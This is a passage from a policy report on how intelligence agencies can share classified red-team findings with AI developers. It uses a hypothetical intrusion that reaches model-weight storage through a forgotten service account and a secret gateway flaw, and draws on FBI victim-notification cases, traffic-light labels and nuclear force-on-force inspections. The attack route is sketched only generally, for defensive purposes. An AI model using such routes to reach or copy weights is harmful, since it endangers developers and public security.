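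The independent reader in step 6 should have everything a curious engineer would have, including the company's logs, a list of the products it uses and any earlier tearlines. An AI model running on the agency's classified network could make a second attempt, since a foreign service that obtained the tearline would probably use an AI model to analyze it.

### The example in three versions

Assume that the testing agreement treats account names and permissions as unclassified. The central paragraphs of the full report might then read as follows.

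> (U) The service account copy-07 can read all model-weight storage. An engineer created it two years ago for a copying job that has since ended.
>
> (TS) The team crossed from the office network to the storage network using a tool that exploits an undisclosed flaw in the gateway's software.
>
> (U) The team listed the weight files and copied the agreed test file. No alarm sounded.
>
> (TS) The team looked for old service accounts because a foreign intelligence service had discussed them in an intercepted message.

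Joining the two unclassified paragraphs would produce a safe but rather poor tearline. A better one uses the procedure.

> (U) The service account copy-07 can read all model-weight storage, although the job it was created for has ended. An intruder on the storage side of the gateway could use it to copy the weights. During the agreed test week, testers used it to read the test file, which contains the phrase "heron lamp 42", and no alarm sounded. Disable the account today, and check all its past logins for any outside the test week. Then find every other account that can read this storage but doesn't currently need to. Within 30 days, make the storage system check each login itself instead of accepting connections because they arrive through the gateway. To test the repair, connect a machine on the storage side of the gateway and try to log in as copy-07. The login should fail and raise an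 alarm. Repeat the test with an active account that has no permission to read the weights.

The shortest version is a one-line warning.

> (U) Review old service accounts that can reach sensitive storage.

| Job for the defender | Full report | Tearline | One-line warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the account | Yes | Yes | Only if a review happens to find it |
| Look for an earlier intruder | Yes, including traces of similar tools | Yes, through the account's logins | No |
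| Depend less on the gateway | Yes, and the company can consider replacing it | Yes, without learning that it failed | No |
| Test the repair | Yes | Yes, from the storage side | No |
| Judge the urgency | Yes | Roughly, from the result and the deadlines | No |
| Give the text to the whole security team | No | Yes | Yes |

The one-line warning is the easiest for the agency to approve, but a large company could reasonably ignore it, since it has thousands of service accounts and no particular reason to check them this week. The FBI has long given hacked companies vague warnings of this kind. With the tearline, forty people can do most of the work that two people could have described from the full report.

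### The Windows flaw of January 2020

The NSA once published a version of this kind. On 14 January 2020, Microsoft released a fix for CVE-2020-0601, a Windows flaw that the agency had found and reported to the company. Windows uses digital certificates to check that a website or program really comes from its supposed maker, but it was not properly checking certificates based on elliptic curves, a common kind of mathematics for digital signatures. An attacker could forge one of these certificates and make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company.

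The NSA's two-page advisory, *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), follows much the same order as the procedure above. It describes the flaw as a property of Windows, lists the affected versions and tells readers to install the patch. For organisations that can't patch every machine at once, it explains which to patch first. It also gives commands for inspecting a suspicious certificate and lists the features that would suggest a forgery. It doesn't describe how the agency found the flaw.

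When reporters asked how the NSA had found the Windows 10 flaw, Anne Neuberger, who led its Cybersecurity Directorate, replied that the agency had people constantly evaluating systems and software, and "that's how we discovered it". According to CyberScoop's *The NSA discovered a severe flaw in Microsoft Windows 10*, she declined to say when that was or how long officials had debated whether to tell Microsoft. She did say that neither the agency nor Microsoft had seen anyone exploit the flaw. Administrators could install the fix without the details she withheld.

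The NSA did let readers see its name, which it had always withheld before. Neuberger said that Microsoft had asked whether it could credit the agency and that "for the first time we said yes", partly to build trust. The name gave administrators a reason to hurry that the technical description alone might not have given them. The government also began briefing the owners of critical networks, such as those in finance, a few days before the announcement so that they could prepare for the repair.

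The case is strong evidence that an agency can hide how it discovered a weakness and still get it repaired. It is much weaker evidence that an agency can keep a tool secret, because the NSA gave up any chance of using this flaw against up-to-date computers, whereas the agency in the example wants its way past the gateway to keep working. Microsoft also had to write the repair, so it presumably received more information than the public did.

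By contrast, the NSA used another Windows flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020). It exploited the flaw with a tool called EternalBlue and warned the company in 2017, before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

### What a reader can still work out

The patch for CVE-2020-0601 revealed the flaw almost at once, even without an account of how it was discovered. The NSA had predicted in its advisory that skilled attackers would understand the flaw "very quickly". Sophos, a security company, reported that on 15 January, one day after the patch was released, the British researcher Saleem Rashid showed a browser accepting a fake page as Microsoft's GitHub site and its certificate as valid. A Danish researcher published working code for making a malicious file look trustworthy, according to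 SecurityWeek.

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the fault was. Instructions for detecting an attack also reveal the flaw. In 2020 the NSA told administrators to suspect certificates whose curve settings only partly matched a standard curve, which comes close to describing how to forge one. The advice did little harm because a patch was already available. The gateway in the example has no patch, and a hint about its flaw would help attackers target every organisation that uses the product.

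The tearline therefore recommends that the storage system check each login itself. A careful consultant might give any company this advice, and it suits many possible causes, including stolen sessions and a badly configured gateway. Advice to replace the gateway would point to the flaw. A broader repair reveals less but requires more work from the company, some of which may be unnecessary.

Times can also be a clue. If the tearline gave the minute when copy-07 became active, an analyst could check the gateway's records for the minutes before it. An unexplained restart would be suspicious. So would finding no records at all, because a connection that left no trace suggests that something is wrong with the gateway itself. The tearline therefore mentions only the test week, which the company already knew because it had agreed to it.

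The company's logs will still show the time of the login even if the uncleared version leaves it out. Engineers who have the account name can find the login themselves, and they should, because they have to search for an earlier intruder. If they find two logins during the test week, they'll need to ask the agency whether both belonged to the testers. The agency can reduce the risk that engineers will suspect the gateway but can't remove it, so it should assume that a good engineer will. If it couldn't tolerate that suspicion, it should have used a different tool for the test.

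Tearlines that are harmless individually can reveal more in combination. If five developers receive the same advice about gateway connections, their security staff may compare notes, or all five may send questions to the same supplier in the same month. To catch this, the agency needs a record of every fact it has released, and the independent reader should see that record along with the new draft.

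### What the company loses

The tearline makes the finding look less serious than it is. Forgotten accounts turn up in nearly every audit, and a manager with a product deadline could easily give this one low priority. The tearline can restore some urgency by describing the result, because "could copy the weights" is alarming however it happened. It can't mention the foreign service, so it gives a deadline instead.

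Pfaff and Ripley (2024), in *Unveiling Public Safety*, a paper for the intelligence agencies' own university, suggest going a little further and releasing an agency's main judgement without the reports behind it. Here the judgement might be that foreign intelligence services look for old service accounts at AI companies. Releasing it would help a great deal in a budget meeting, but would also alert those services that somebody had noticed. The agency might therefore approve the release only after several public cases had made the judgement unremarkable.

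Proof that the red team got in is easier to preserve. Before the test, the company can put a random phrase in a file in its weight storage without telling the red team what it is. If the tearline contains the phrase, someone read the file. The engineers then don't have to take the agency's word for the result, and the phrase reveals nothing about the tool the team used. But it proves only that the team got in, so the company still has to trust the agency's description of what was wrong.

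The hardest thing to replace is what a defender learns by following the whole route. An engineer who could retrace it from the office network would notice other problems, such as a second gateway of the same make or an alarm that nobody had connected. The tearline begins on the storage side, so it leaves out the first half of the route. The team can make up for some of this by listing every ordinary weakness it noticed, including those it didn't use.

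The company may also wrongly think it has finished the repairs. To keep the engineers looking, the tearline could end with "these repairs do not close every route the team found". In this example, that sentence would also reveal that a secret route exists, and the engineers would look first at the gateway. If the storage will be safe even with the gateway open, the sentence is unnecessary. Otherwise the agency should include it and accept the risk to its tool, because the company volunteered for the test to find out whether its weights were safe.

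### The dispute over overclassification

Critics of American secrecy would say that a company should seldom need a sanitised version, because agencies classify far too much. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, but the complaint persists. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* called the classification standards so subjective that the CIA can insist on secrecy for a document the State Department has approved for release.

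Nobody knows how much information the government classifies unnecessarily. The last government-wide count covers 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone applies an existing decision to a new document. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Even a reliable total would include both necessary and unnecessary classification, without showing how much was unnecessary.

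Some of the better evidence of overclassification comes from insiders. Pfaff and Ripley, writing in a personal capacity, describe officers who classify their work "just to be on the safe side", and say every one of them has needlessly classified an email inviting a colleague to lunch. They want a new category for information that agencies may release to private-sector security partners. The Knight Institute wants Congress to define damage to national security in law, fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and reward staff who successfully challenge classification decisions.

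The agencies also have serious reasons for caution. Pfaff and Ripley cite former intelligence officials who warned that an adversary can sometimes work backwards from a released fact to its source, then feed the source false information or, if it is a person, arrest them. Foreign services and potential informants may stop talking to an agency that seems careless. A company may mishandle what it receives. If a released judgement turns out to be wrong, people may be slower to believe the next one, as happened after the faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Grossman also expected agencies to object that an unclassified version would further slow an already slow review process, and that analysts would hedge to avoid public ridicule.

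The argument has become more pressing for AI companies. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that knowledge of how hostile actors seek and use dangerous AI capabilities remains highly classified. She says several research institutes now want more intelligence to reach the leading developers, and she argues for a centre where government and industry would combine what they know about AI threats. She considers cyber attacks the easier case because organisations for sharing unclassified information about them already exist. She is more worried about biological misuse, where the useful intelligence is more sensitive and no such arrangements exist.

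Most of this dispute is about whole reports, but the case for classifying a red-team finding can differ from one paragraph to the next. The critics are right that marking copy-07's name Top Secret would only delay the repair, while the agencies are right that the paragraph on the gateway tool should be classified. If an official classifies both paragraphs the same way, each side has a fair complaint.

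The incentives still favour secrecy. An official who approves the release of a fact may have to explain why if it leads to the loss of a tool, but few people will ever connect the theft of a company's weights to a fact that was withheld. In *Towards a Cybersecurity Information Sharing Classification System*, Chabinsky (2015), a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, proposed reversing the definitions of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret so that an official would also rate the damage to national security from *not* sharing. He admitted that this might not be practical.

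An agency could use his idea in a tearline without a new classification system. For each fact the writer wants to withhold, the agency could require one sentence on the harm from releasing it and another on the harm from withholding it. The writer would find it very hard to describe the harm from releasing the name of the account.

### When no safe version exists

Sometimes nothing useful can be written without revealing the method. Suppose there was no forgotten account and the gateway's flaw alone gave access to the weights. Describing the weakness would then reveal the tool, however the description was worded.

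The agency can still ask for a protective change without explaining the cause. The published policy for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the American government uses to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, mentions "adopting a mitigation strategy short of full disclosure". In the example, the agency could recommend that the developer put a second barrier of a different make behind the first, or cut the connection between the office network and the weight storage. Both are expensive, and a company will want to know why they are needed. It might agree more readily if the testing agreement had set aside money for a few unexplained repairs.

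The developer could also hire a private firm to look for the flaw using only public methods. Anything the firm discovered for itself would belong to the developer and would be unclassified. The agency must not steer the firm towards the gateway, since that would pass on the secret, so the firm has to examine everything between the office network and the weights and may miss the flaw. A clean report would be worse than none if it led the developer to believe that the gateway was sound.

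If neither approach protects the weights, the agency can brief a few people in secret, which complicates the repair, or it can give up the tool and report the flaw to the manufacturer. The red team should not decide alone, because it has an interest in keeping the tool. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process brings in officials from outside the agency, and it led to the disclosure of CVE-2020-0601. Those officials would have to compare the tool's value abroad with the harm from a theft of the weights, and consider how likely it is that a foreign service has found the same flaw. If they delay disclosure, they should set a date to review the decision, because the developer's weights remain exposed in the meantime.

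## FBI warnings to hacked companies and why they are often vague

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates federal crimes and counters foreign spies inside the United States, regularly tells private organisations that they have been hacked. It often learns of these hacks from secret sources, and the people it tells usually have no clearance. No comparable public record exists for classified red-team findings, so these warnings are the best evidence of how uncleared security teams cope with a partial version of a secret.

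Much of what the public knows about the process comes from the Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, released in April 2019 with its classified passages blacked out.

### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose the NSA is watching a server that foreign spies have rented, and sees data arriving there from an American company. The company may have no idea that anything is wrong. The NSA reports what it saw, and the FBI takes over. The audit described these steps:

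1. CyWatch, the coordination unit in the FBI's cyber division, rates how serious the incident is.
2. A "threat manager", a headquarters supervisor responsible for that particular threat, decides whether to notify the victim.
3. CyWatch assigns the job to whichever of the 56 field offices covers the company's area.
4. An agent from that office contacts the company, preferably in person unless the two already know each other.

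For serious incidents, the agencies involved are also supposed to hold a conference call, ideally within four hours, to agree on who will approach the victim and what to tell them.

The agent who speaks to the company may know very little about the case. Agents told the auditors that some of the requests they received had too little detail for them to give a useful warning.

An FBI agent can have good reason to warn a hacked company but be allowed to say very little about why. Under Justice Department guidelines, investigators must notify victims unless doing so would interfere with an investigation, and under the FBI cyber division's own guide, agents should consider it even then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued for the FBI's procedures, reads them more strongly. According to its *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’*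 (2019), agents should notify victims even if this may interfere with another investigation or an intelligence operation. But the division's policy on sharing information does not allow agents to share details if doing so would interfere with operations, sources or methods.

When the FBI warns a company, it often also asks for the company's logs, or for permission to watch the intruder on the company's network. The company can refuse unless the FBI has a subpoena or other legal order.

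### Four reasons for saying so little

The first reason is that the intelligence other agencies give the FBI is almost always classified Secret or higher, and agents have to ask for a lower classification before they can pass on the details. While they wait, the company may be deleting the logs it would need to investigate the hack.

Privacy rules can also delay a warning. Intelligence agencies hide the names and internet addresses of Americans and American organisations in their reports. This practice, called masking, protects people the agency was not investigating, but it also hides the victim from the FBI. The auditors found that protecting victims' identities had delayed some notifications, and told the FBI to work with the NSA on a faster way to get unclassified details.

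Agents have another reason to hold back during a live investigation. An intruder who notices engineers searching for him may change his tools or erase his traces. Some agents feared that a second warning from another agency would frighten a victim company that had agreed to let the FBI monitor its systems, or would spoil a court-approved intelligence wiretap.

Sometimes, though, the government doesn't know much. Someone watching the spies' server sees the company's public internet address, which thousands of office computers may share. The company's router keeps track of which connection belongs to which computer. To find the right computer, an engineer needs the exact time of the connection, a surviving copy of the router's records, and usually the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another.

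A company can't tell from a vague warning why it is vague, but the right response depends on the reason. If the agent is waiting for permission to release a date, the engineers should preserve their logs and keep asking. If the FBI knows nothing more, the engineers should start a broad search of their own. An agent can usually say "I have told you everything we know" or "I know more but can't share it yet" without revealing a source.

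### The Democratic National Committee, 2015 to 2016

In September 2015 an FBI agent called the main switchboard of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's national organisation. He was put through to the help desk, which transferred him to Yared Tamene, a contractor who served as the DNC's IT director. Tamene later described the call under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*.

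The agent asked him to look for web traffic to a site whose address had a particular ending. The agent gave no dates or times, and did not identify the computer sending the traffic or the internet address receiving it. He said the intruders might be a group called the Dukes, which security researchers have linked to Russian intelligence, and asked for a search that wouldn't alert them.

Tamene's team searched the DNC's firewall and system logs and found nothing. They also looked up the Dukes on computers outside the DNC's network and found an article by a security company, but Tamene didn't remember concluding from it that the intruders were Russian. In an internal memo that the *New York Times* quoted in December 2016, he wrote that he had no way of telling whether the call was a prank. He told the House committee that he took the warning very seriously, but rated his concern at about four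 or five out of ten.

The agent kept in touch at least once a month. Tamene understood that the agent's information came from other intelligence agencies and was already three weeks to a month old. Each time, the agent described the same kind of activity, and the team searched again without success. Tamene said he was grateful for the calls but found the information "frustrating in how redacted it was".

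The team began to wonder whether its firewall was recording the right traffic. It got funding for a new firewall, which arrived in February 2016, and switched it on in March, at first only to monitor traffic. Tamene and two of his engineers had met the agent in person in January, four months after the first call.

The request for discretion also left Tamene's supervisor without a written warning to forward to the DNC's leaders. The intruders might have been reading the DNC's email, so Tamene sensibly told his supervisor about the FBI's calls only in person or by telephone.

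The DNC found evidence of an intrusion in April, when Tamene's concern rose to ten. The security firm CrowdStrike helped it remove the intruders in June, about nine months after the first call. The Dukes had probably been inside since the summer of 2015.

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, entered the DNC's network separately from the Dukes in April 2016, and its theft led to WikiLeaks publishing about 20,000 DNC emails in July. Removing the Dukes in the autumn of 2015 would not necessarily have kept the GRU out, but the DNC would have had better logs and much more reason to watch them.

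The warning did not reach many people inside the government either. The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* confirms that the FBI approached DNC staff many times and eventually tried to reach the leadership. Yet most administration officials the committee interviewed remembered first learning of the intrusion from the news media. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 14 June 2016, after the DNC approached the newspaper. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, regarded the intrusion as ordinary espionage and a matter for the FBI.

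CyberScoop reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee later faulted the FBI's "victim-driven" approach, saying that reliance on the victim had hindered part of the investigation. Axios' *The missed cyber opportunity in the Senate Intel report on Russia* (2020) noted that the committee wanted the FBI to build stronger systems for alerting hacked organisations outside government but did not detail what political campaigns should do to protect themselves.

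State election offices had a similar experience in 2016. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned them in late summer and autumn, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the alerts contained too little information and did not go to the right people, according to *Senate Intel Releases Election Security Findings in First Volume* (Office of Senator Mark R. Warner, 2019). The states could have acted on the alerts, but the alerts gave them no clear reason to take this threat more seriously than the many others they hear about.

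### What the auditors found in 2019

The DNC was an unusually prominent victim, but the inspector general's auditors examined how the FBI warned victims more widely, mainly from November 2014 to December 2017. They interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices, spoke to NSA and Homeland Security staff, and heard from 14 organisations that had received warnings. They also examined Cyber Guardian, the FBI's tracking system, which held 20,803 notifications by the end of that period.

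| What the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Dates in Cyber Guardian | At least 61 warnings supposedly given before anyone had observed the intrusion |
| How 31 field agents requested warnings | 29 did not use the type of request that flags a warning for the tracking system, and five had never heard of it |
| One large national security case | The tracking system contained only 34% of the warnings that the auditors found in a sample of the case's files |
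| Letters about victims' legal rights in that case | None of the 44 victims they checked had received one |
| The 14 organisations | Seven had received at least one warning that was too late or too thin, and four were dissatisfied overall |

One of the 14 heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm. In another case, the FBI contacted the wrong person.

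The auditors chose these 14 organisations themselves, so the result does not establish a 50% failure rate across all warnings. Most of the 14 thought highly of the FBI, and 13 said they volunteered information to their local office. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the auditors could not work out how long the FBI usually took to warn a victim, because the records were poor.

Some agents deliberately left records out. Two agents knew of colleagues who avoided labelling an organisation as a victim in the case system, because the label could trigger a letter about its rights. One agent feared that the letter would upset a delicate agreement to monitor the victim's network. In national security cases, the letters rarely went out anyway. Infotel (2019), a Canadian news site, linked this to a 2017 Associated Press investigation that found the FBI had failed to warn people whose personal email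 Russian hackers were targeting.

The audit made 13 recommendations, 12 of them to the FBI. The most important for the companies were a minimum standard for what a warning must contain and a standard for how quickly it must arrive. Others were for better tracking, interagency planning calls for every incident of medium severity or above, and the faster arrangement with the NSA.

The FBI accepted all 12 recommendations made to it. It promised to add the minimum content for warnings and guidance on their timeliness to its policy guide, train agents, and add fields to its case system that would prevent many errors. The Justice Department objected to the wording of the thirteenth recommendation, which was to update its guidelines for victims, though it was already reviewing them. The auditors marked every recommendation "resolved", meaning they had received an acceptable response but were still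 waiting for evidence that the work had been done.

The FBI was also replacing Cyber Guardian with a system called CyNERGY, which would show how long each victim had waited. But CyNERGY would still depend on agents choosing the right type of request. It would also run on a Secret network, as Cyber Guardian did. Homeland Security had said technical constraints kept it from entering its own warnings in Cyber Guardian.

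A later review is more favourable, but it covers the sharing of cyber threat information in general rather than warnings to hacked companies. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that this sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, and that nearly all the departments it covered shared information in a timely and adequate manner. Most of this information consists of technical signs of an attack and ways to block it, which agencies can send to thousands of organisations at once. A company that receives a list of suspicious addresses still has to find out for itself whether it is a victim.

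### Microsoft's customers and the telephone companies

Two Chinese espionage campaigns have since tested the government's ability to warn large numbers of victims. In one, in May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read Exchange Online mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Microsoft ran the mail service, so it could identify the accounts from its own records. Representative Don Bacon, one of the victims, said in August that the FBI had told him which of his accounts the hackers had entered and had given him the dates, 15 May to 16 June. That is far more detail than the DNC received.

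The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, published its report on the intrusion in April 2024. It recommended that cloud companies and the government develop better ways to notify and support victims. One idea was an alert for the most serious cases, modelled on the Amber Alerts that American phones display when a child has been abducted. Such an alert would help because an unexpected email about a hacked account looks exactly like an attempt to hack one. It would be less useful to a company's engineers, who need details that don't fit on a phone screen. The board can't follow up its proposals because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

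In the other campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into American telephone companies. The White House had counted nine by the end of 2024. The hackers stole records of a very large number of calls and listened to the conversations of a much smaller group of people, mostly in government and politics. The FBI notified people in the smaller group, but NBC News reported in December 2024 that most of those whose call records had been stolen had heard nothing. By August 2025 the FBI had warned roughly 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in them.

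A warning that hackers have "shown an interest" in a company could mean anything from a scan of its network to a theft. Warning 600 organisations quickly is probably better than waiting until the FBI has the full story for each one, provided the FBI makes clear how much it knows in each case. A security team that can't tell whether its company is a possible target or a confirmed victim will have trouble deciding whether to shut down a router that carries customers' calls.

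### Warnings to AI developers

No public account describes the FBI warning an AI developer in 2025 or 2026 that spies had entered its network. This is weak evidence that no such warning was given, since the FBI rarely names the victims it warns and companies seldom announce the warnings. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

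In the known examples, AI developers held the information themselves. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the *New York Times* reported the following year that the company had told its staff and board but not the FBI. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that it had notified the affected ones. An AI developer may therefore need to know how to write a good warning as well as receive one.

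### The minimum a useful warning contains

Agents and victims gave the auditors similar lists of what a useful warning contains: the affected internet address, the date or range of dates, and a description of the activity that engineers can search for in their logs. The agents added an unclassified tearline that they are allowed to hand over. The DNC case shows that recipients also need a way to verify the sender and a contact who can answer questions.

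| Part of the warning | What the recipient can do with it | What the DNC had from the first call |
|---|---|---|
| A sender they can verify | Treat the warning as real | A call through the switchboard |
| The affected machine or account | Isolate it and preserve its data | Nothing beyond the DNC's network as a whole |
| A time window | Find the right logs before they expire | Nothing |
| Something to search for | Confirm the intrusion and find other affected machines | The ending of a web address and the name of a group |
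| A contact who can answer | Resolve doubts without guessing | An agent who depended on other agencies for his information |

A short message can contain all five. Suppose the FBI learns that spies are taking data from an AI developer. An agent could deliver this text by hand:

> This warning is from the FBI's San Francisco office. To verify it, call the number on the FBI's public website and ask for Agent Lee. On 3 March, between 02:10 and 04:45 UTC, a computer using your public address ending in .18 sent data to the outside address below. We do not know which computer it was or what it sent. Save your router and firewall logs now, then search them for that outside address from 1 January onwards. Until you know that your email and chat are safe, discuss this only in person or by telephone. Agent Lee will call on Thursday to answer questions.

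The message doesn't name the spies or explain how the FBI knows, but it does reveal that the government knows about one of their servers. Anyone who obtained the message could tell the spies. If the agency can observe the operation only through that server, officials may want to leave its address out. The exact times would then matter even more, because engineers could still look for a large transfer from the company's public address during those two and a half hours.

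A company can make such a warning more useful by giving the local FBI office the name of a security contact who is available at night, and by telling its switchboard and help desk where to send a call from the government. It should also keep network logs for at least a year, since a warning can arrive nine months late. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service, Early Warning, in which organisations register their internet addresses and contacts in advance, so a warning is much less likely to reach the wrong person.

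### How a red-team finding differs

A government red team knows what it did. In the example of the forgotten service account, it knows when it logged in as copy-07, which machine it used and which files it opened. The company agreed to the test, so it knows who the sender is and has a contact. There is no suspect to alert. The red team therefore mostly avoids three of the FBI's problems (a live investigation, a masked victim and a lack of knowledge). If the finding is still vague, someone probably decided to withhold the details.

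An agency that runs a red team may have a stronger motive than the FBI to withhold technical details. The FBI is usually warning a company about an enemy's tool and would be glad to see every company block it, whereas the red team's tool belongs to the agency itself. The record of FBI warnings is therefore good evidence of what engineers need, but much weaker evidence of how willing an agency would be to provide it.

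The red team may also not know of any actual spying, whereas an FBI warning starts from a known case. If the engineers search old logins and find one that neither the red team nor any employee can explain, the developer should save the logs and call the FBI itself.

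## Restricted channels that need no security clearance

An unclassified tearline can still help a thief. Until the developer in the example disables copy-07, a page that names the account and what it can read would show a thief how to reach the model weights. The forty people on the security team need that page, and a supplier may need part of it, but it shouldn't go any further. Several systems restrict this kind of information without requiring a personnel clearance. They differ mostly in what happens to someone who breaks their rules.

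### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams in many countries use Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels to tell recipients how widely they may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. They may not tell even their colleagues.
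- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients tell people who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients. **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** leaves out the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** lets recipients share within their professional community, but not publicly.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

Under a TLP:RED label, the few people at the developer who know about the account still couldn't tell the colleagues who have to remove it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT fits better because it allows sharing within the company. But the gateway's supplier is neither part of the company nor one of its clients, so the developer would need the agency's permission before telling the supplier anything.

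TLP has no legal force of its own. It sets no rules for encryption, locks or vetting, and the usual penalty for ignoring a label is that the sender shares less next time. A group can make the labels binding on its members. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, has done this by making TLP part of its operating rules, as its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* explains. A testing agreement could also make the labels binding with one clause.

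*Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol*, issued by the Biden White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in October 2024, commits federal agencies to following Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) markings on cybersecurity information that people and companies voluntarily share. The commitment doesn't apply where it conflicts with existing law or policy, an exception quoted in ONCD's announcement, *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024). A TLP marking therefore can't stop an agency from answering a valid freedom-of-information request. The commitment would cover the logs and network diagrams that a developer gives the red team, but not the finding that the red team shares with the developer.

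### Controlled unclassified information

American agencies have a more formal marking for their own material, "controlled unclassified information", which covers government information that is not classified but whose handling and release are restricted by rule. President Obama created the system in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". An agency may use the marking only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting that kind of information. The National Archives keeps the list of approved categories, which includes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.

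Readers need a lawful government purpose, which can include helping the government as a contractor or partner. They don't need a clearance, and they can be foreigners unless the agency adds a marking that excludes them. Without that marking, the developer's whole team could read the tearline.

The rules bind federal agencies directly, but they bind a company only through a contract or other agreement. Defence contractors, for instance, agree to apply about a hundred security requirements to any network that holds this information. An AI developer without such a contract is bound only by the agreements it has signed. The marking itself doesn't make a leak a crime, though the law behind a particular category of information may. An agency also can't refuse a public request for a document just because it is marked, and still needs one of the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

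The agency would also have to find a category that fits. The list includes one for weaknesses in information systems, but the law behind it mainly concerns the government's own computers. An official might have to interpret the category broadly to cover a private company's forgotten account.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the closest parallel to a red-team test of an AI developer. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, uses mock attackers to test their guards.

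The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 describes how these "force-on-force" inspections work. In the first phase, inspectors walk around the site, learn the guards' positions, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write attack scenarios aimed at likely weak points, with advice from serving special operations troops. In the second phase, a mock adversary force tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One guard force fights the mock attackers with simulated weapons while another protects the real plant. If the exercise exposes a significant weakness, the plant takes any temporary measures needed while it works on a lasting fix.

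Guards performed effectively in 34 of the 38 exercises in 2024, and the other four were inconclusive. That record probably makes the guards look better than they are, since staff at a plant that has to field a second guard force know the attack is coming. The NRC's ordinary cybersecurity inspections revealed far more problems, accounting for 56 of the 121 security findings at power plants that year.

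Much of what these tests reveal is Safeguards Information, a legal category between classified and public. As of mid-July 2026, the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers a plant's security plans, alarm layouts and guard procedures, as well as any part of an inspection report that reveals "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities". It excludes anything classified.

An employee who wants access must have a need to know and pass a fingerprint-based FBI criminal-history check. The employee must also be "trustworthy and reliable", which the plant usually judges from a wider background check covering past jobs, education and references. Access does not require American citizenship. A similar rule for AI developers could therefore admit the foreign engineer who built the weight storage, although an FBI check will reveal little about someone who moved to the country recently.

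| Handling the papers | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| In use | An authorised person must keep control of them |
| Unattended | A locked security container with nothing on it to show what is inside |
| Marking | "Safeguards Information" on every page, and on the first page the name of the official who decided this, the date and a warning of penalties |
| Copying | As few copies as the work needs, without asking the author |
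| Sending | Two sealed envelopes by post or tracked courier, or approved encryption |
| Computers | No connection to any network that unauthorised people can use |
| Disposal | Burning, shredding or another method that prevents reconstruction |

A security team could work under these rules. Its members could discuss a finding at their desks if everyone in earshot had access, and they could copy a page without waiting for the agency's consent. The computer rule would be the most awkward for an AI developer, because its engineers would want to track the repair in the company's ordinary ticketing system. They would need a separate system open only to vetted staff instead.

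Unlike TLP, the rules for Safeguards Information carry serious penalties. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who wilfully breaks them can go to prison for up to two years, or up to twenty if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The NRC can also impose civil penalties, which the Act set at up to $100,000 per violation per day before inflation adjustments.

The public receives only general information. Congress gets the annual report in classified and unclassified versions, and the unclassified one gives national totals. For each plant, the NRC publishes whether a security finding was "green" (very low significance) or more serious, but not how much more serious. Once a plant has fixed a weakness, officials may release the details after considering whether other plants have similar systems. The same check would make sense if several AI developers relied on the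 same gateway.

In the example, a Safeguards-style category could hold the weakness, the evidence and most of the route, while the gateway tool and the intercepted message would remain classified. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because their exercises don't depend on a secret technique that the government wants to use again elsewhere. Their mock attackers imitate a "design-basis threat", the government's description of the attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat.

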